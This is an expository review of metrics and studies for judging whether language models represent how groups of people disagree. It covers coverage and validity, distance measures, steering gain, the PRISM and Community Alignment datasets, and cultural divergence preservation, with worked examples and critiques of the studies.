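A developer who trains a model on people's preferences, or on the norms of their communities, may claim that it represents how groups disagree. To support that claim, according to Wu and Bodhwani, the developer has to name a reference group, collect its answers from real people, and use a measure that fits the form of pluralism in question.

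### Measures for the three forms of pluralism

Overton pluralism needs two measures. Let H be the set of views that people hold or find defensible, and M the set of views in the model's reply. Then

coverage = |M ∩ H| / |H|, validity = |M ∩ H| / |M|

where |M ∩ H| is the number of views in both sets. On the question of car-free streets, people hold three views. A reply that gives two of them and adds a ban on all private cars, which nobody supports, has a coverage of 2/3 and a validity of 2/3. A reply that lists ten proposals, including all three real views, has a coverage of 1 but a validity of only 0.3. Coverage alone would reward a model for padding its answers.

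Somebody also has to decide whether two differently worded answers express the same view. OvertonBench, a benchmark with 60 questions, instead measures how well people feel represented. According to *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), the benchmark sorts people into clusters by opinion. It then averages, within each cluster, ratings from 1 to 5 of how well a reply represents each person. A judge model can predict these ratings for new replies. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) objects that adding views to a reply always improves the benchmark's score, even though adding one group's view can lower another group's approval and long replies are harder to read.

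For distributional pluralism, the developer compares the model's answers with the group's. If P(y) and Q(y) are the shares that choose answer y, a simple measure is the total variation distance:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

It runs from 0 for identical shares to 1 for no overlap. Another common measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with their average, A:

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(y) log₂( P(y)/A(y) ) + ½ Σ Q(y) log₂( Q(y)/A(y) )

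Suppose a group splits 70/20/10 over three answers. One model answers 70/30/0 and another 60/30/10. Both have a total variation distance of 0.1 from the group, but the first model never gives the third answer, which 10% of the group chose. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.057 for the first model and 0.010 for the second. Even 0.057 looks small on a scale from 0 to 1, so Wu and Bodhwani recommend checking separately for missing answers.

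For steerable pluralism, the question is whether naming a group moves the model towards that group's real answers:

gain = D(model's default answers, group's answers) − D(steered answers, group's answers)

where D is a distance such as total variation. Suppose 70% of a group answers yes to some question, and the model says yes 50% of the time by default. When told to answer as a member of the group, it says yes 95% of the time. The gain is 0.20 − 0.25 = −0.05. The model responded strongly and in the right direction, but it ended up further from the group than it started. Wu and Bodhwani also recommend including questions on which groups agree, since a model that changes its answer there is inventing a difference.

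The human shares are estimates too. If a survey reached only 50 members of a subgroup and the true share is 30%, the survey's estimate has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, so a model that differs from that estimate by five points may still be correct.

### Errors that cancel out

A model can match a population's overall answers and still be badly wrong about every group in it. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, two groups of equal size choose between options A and B, and the model predicts each group's answers for the other.

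| | People who choose A | Model's answers for A | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 80% | 20% | 0.6 |
| Group 2 | 20% | 80% | 0.6 |
| Both together | 50% | 50% | 0 |

A developer who checked only the bottom row would find a perfect match. This hypothetical example shows why a claim about groups needs a separate error measurement for each group.

Few researchers have tested all of this. Wu and Bodhwani collected 70 works that were public by October 14, 2026. They found that 29 of these had both a clear form of pluralism and a real group of people as the reference. Some of the 29 fell into more than one category, so there are 38 entries in total.

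| | Whole population | Country or region | Subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 |

None of the 29 examines whether a model covers the range of views within a country or a subgroup. A model could therefore do well on every existing Overton test and still present Republicans, for example, as all holding one view. Wu and Bodhwani suggest asking several well-sampled groups the same contested question and recording which views each finds defensible.

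The counts depend on judgement calls. Only one person coded each work, and one of the four Overton entries is doubtful because the paper describes its aim as distributional. The survey also has no column for situations or relationships, so it can record that Ruth's age group prefers short refusals, but not that the same people want short refusals for a manager and long ones for a mother.

### Whose ratings, and of which replies

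Much of the research on real disagreement uses PRISM, the dataset in which users seldom mentioned values when explaining their choices. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 models in late 2023. Participants chose their own topics but were asked to make some conversations about their values and others about something controversial. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant scored every reply on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect".

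The best model depended on which participants the researchers counted. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places in the ranking among participants in the United States, and Mistral 7B rose seven places among those in Africa. Rankings based on 100 people were noisy, so some of this movement may be chance. In the representative American sample, even the most popular model was a participant's top choice only 45% of the time when it appeared alongside other models. The researchers also simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. Models chosen by 100 white Americans suited the population as a whole better than models chosen by a representative group of 100 Americans, but they suited non-white Americans worse.

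PRISM also has some evidence on differences within a person. Before the conversations, participants rated how important qualities such as factuality and creativity were to them in general. These ratings correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for preferring a particular reply. Kirk and colleagues think the conversation, the models or the design of the task could explain this, so the weak correlation doesn't show that people's priorities changed.

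PRISM is poorly suited to comparing groups directly, because participants wrote their own prompts and so only one person rated each set of replies. The replies may also have been too alike to reveal different preferences. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people want a reply that draws on their faith, others a secular one. If the model offers four secular replies, everyone picks a secular reply, and the data can't show that anyone wanted one that drew on their faith.

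Zhang and colleagues tested how common this is by asking 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between replies written to express different values. The two contrasts that mattered most were between traditional and secular values, and between self-expression and "survival" values, such as economic and physical security. In every country, people's scores were spread out on both. In English, replies from all 21 models tested were almost entirely secular and self-expressive, within a range that covered only 41% of people's scores.

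Some of the spread among people is probably noise. Each person's score on a contrast came from about seven questions at most, and someone who chose at random would often score well above or below the middle. Each model's score was an average over more questions, so the models' scores would be closer together. But noise doesn't explain why the models all leaned the same way.

Developers usually get candidate replies by running a model several times. In sets of four such replies, 15% contained a reply expressing traditional values and 30% contained one expressing survival values. When researchers instead asked a model to write four replies at once that "represent diverse values", these shares rose to 60% and 53%. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because each reply makes similar ones in the same set less likely.

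Using more varied candidate replies made a large difference to training. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o choose the replies to PRISM's prompts that best fitted a given value, such as tradition. Models fine-tuned on these choices were barely more traditional than before when the candidates came from ordinary sampling, even from 21 different models. With varied candidates from a single model, the fine-tuned versions beat the original about 70% to 90% of the time. GPT-4o also judged the results, and the experiment used no real person's preferences, so it shows that models can learn such a preference but not that people hold it.

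The researchers used the new method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of real people's choices.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Typical number of conversations per person | 6 | 26 |
| People per prompt | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

Eldagla and colleagues found almost no personal signal in PRISM, possibly because the replies were too alike. But they also found almost none in Community Alignment, where people had more varied replies to choose from. Community Alignment's choice of topics may be part of the reason, since *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* notes that it contains no political prompts.

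### Training on one group's feedback

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model changes when the feedback comes from a different group. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate the replies that a model without safety training gave to prompts about gender. Men rated the replies 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than White participants did. These percentages come from an ordinal regression, so they probably describe odds, not points on the scale.

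Members of the same group often disagreed too. Agreement about toxicity ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance.

The researchers then fine-tuned separate versions of seven models on each group's ratings. Versions trained on women's ratings were 3.4 percentage points less toxic than those trained on men's. Versions trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and versions trained on White and Black participants' ratings differed by 4.7 points.

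GPT-4o-mini gave all these scores. They matched human experts' scores 85% of the time, but they are still based on one standard for every group. A model trained on Black participants' ratings might score lower because those participants have a different idea of emotional awareness, yet still suit them very well. To calculate a steering gain, the researchers would have had to compare each model with the judgements of the group whose ratings it was trained on.

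Technical choices had larger effects than the choice of group. About three people rated each reply, and the researchers tried five ways of handling their disagreements.

| Training data | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| One person's rating | −0.146 |
| Only replies with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is a useful signal that developers should preserve. The table only partly supports this. Unanimous replies were about 15% of the total, so the version trained on them had far less data. Averaging also discards the disagreement, yet it did almost as well as keeping every rating. The advantage over majority voting may come from keeping information about how toxic a reply seemed, which would also explain why five-point ratings worked better than a yes-or-no scale (−0.242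 against −0.198). The algorithm also mattered. When the researchers trained for low toxicity and emotional awareness together, direct preference optimization cut toxicity by 0.159 and a reinforcement learning method called GRPO cut it by 0.020.

Reducing toxicity is a different goal from representing disagreement, because a model can learn from every rating and still give all users the same polite answer.

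### Cases where people are split

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured disagreement directly. They used 1,618 personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly, and 51,776 verdicts from other users. For each dilemma, they asked a model for as many verdicts as people had given, then compared the share of the model's verdicts that found the behaviour acceptable with the share of people's verdicts that did. With two possible verdicts, the absolute difference between these shares equals the total variation distance.

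The GPT models were off by about 25 percentage points on average, and a panel of different models by 22. All of them did well when people agreed. When people were evenly split, the GPT models were off by about 34 points and the panel by 30, because even the best models often gave the same verdict nearly every time, usually "acceptable". Telling a model to answer as a Reddit user of a certain age and gender didn't help.

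The models also gave a narrower range of reasons than people did. The researchers sorted the values in each explanation into 60 categories. The ten most common categories made up 81.6% of the models' mentions and 35.2% of people's. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions, compared with 5.5% of people's.

Russo and colleagues address this problem by varying the values in the prompt. For each topic, they estimate how often people appeal to each value. Then, for every verdict, they draw a few values at random in those proportions and ask the model to judge the dilemma by them. The average error fell from 22 points to 8, and in the most divided cases from 31 to 5.

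In the most divided group of dilemmas, between 40% and 60% of people found the behaviour acceptable, so a model that was equally likely to give either verdict would also be off by about 5 points. That model would do very badly on dilemmas where people agree, so the overall figure of 8 is better evidence that the method works than the figure of 5. The researchers estimated the value frequencies from the same explanations they used in the comparison, and they didn't test the method on a different population. People who judge strangers on Reddit may disagree differently from the general public.

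### Flattening and caricature

A model can also get the size of the differences between groups wrong. Suppose 60% of people in one country and 40% in another answer yes. A model that predicts 50% for both misses the difference between the countries, while a model that predicts 70% and 30% doubles it. Both models are off by 10 points for each country, so their average errors are the same.

Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, propose a measure that separates the two. For each question, they average the countries' answers, with equal weight for each country, and calculate the Jensen-Shannon divergence between each country and this average. The mean over all countries and questions is the cultural divergence, CD. They then calculate

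CDP = CD of the simulated answers / CD of the real answers

A value below 100% indicates flattening, and a value above 100% indicates caricature. The percentages make changes in the gap between countries look larger than they are, because the divergence grows roughly with the square of the gap. In the example, the model that answers 70% and 30% doubles the real gap but gets a CDP of about 415%.

Chae and colleagues had four open-weight models simulate 300 people per country, using three kinds of prompt. The table gives the results for one model, Qwen3.5-27B, on six questions from the World Values Survey in six countries.

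| Prompt | Average divergence from each country's real answers | CDP |
|---|---|---|
| An average person born and living in the country | 0.247 | 439% |
| An invented character from the country | 0.123 | 61% |
| A detailed profile with random traits | 0.085 | 27% |

The detailed profiles came closest to each country's real answers but roughly halved the differences between countries. They reduced these differences most in all eight tests, which covered the four models on this survey and on a personality questionnaire. A developer who chose the prompt with the lowest error would usually have picked the one that made countries most alike. Losing the differences barely affects the error. Giving every country the same average answers would cause an error only 9% as large as the typical simulation's error on the values survey.

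Parts of the result come from how the researchers wrote the prompts. They drew the traits in the detailed profiles without regard to country, which would make any two countries look alike. The prompt for an average person probably produces nearly the same answer all 300 times, which would exaggerate the differences between countries. Still, the flattening fits Yao and colleagues' finding that simulated subgroups differed less from one another than real ones did.

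Chae and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can't detect when a model swaps two countries' answers, because the differences between the countries stay the same size. In Wu and Bodhwani's reversed-groups example, the model would get a perfect CDP of 100% and a total error of zero. Only the separate error for each group would reveal the mistake.

### Why accuracy for individuals is not enough

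A model that predicts individual users well may still fail to capture how they disagree, unless its predictions are perfect and cover a representative sample. If a model can't tell which members of a group want which reply, it is right most often when it always predicts the majority's choice, which leaves out everyone else. If it instead predicts each choice as often as the group makes it, its predictions match the group's mix of choices but are right less often, just as proportional matching gave fewer users their favourite reply. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) notes the same trade-off in research on simulated people, where matching a distribution better can reduce accuracy on single responses.

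*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) shows how large the problem can be. A digital twin is a language model that answers as a particular person, here based on that person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. The researchers compared people with their twins on 164 new outcomes. To score accuracy, they divided the average error by the length of the scale and subtracted the result from 1.

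| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| None, with random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| All earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The twins' accuracy was 0.748, only slightly above the 0.734 scored by a model with no information about the person. Their answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Most of the accuracy came from predicting answers close to what people in general would give, so it shows little about disagreement. The correlations show that the twins captured some real differences between people. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) also found that many models stayed close to the population's typical scores on personality questionnaires.

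Average accuracy can also hide poor predictions for a minority. If a model predicts which of two replies users prefer with 95% accuracy for nine-tenths of its users and 50% accuracy for the rest, its overall accuracy is 90.5%, even though it does no better than chance for the smaller group.
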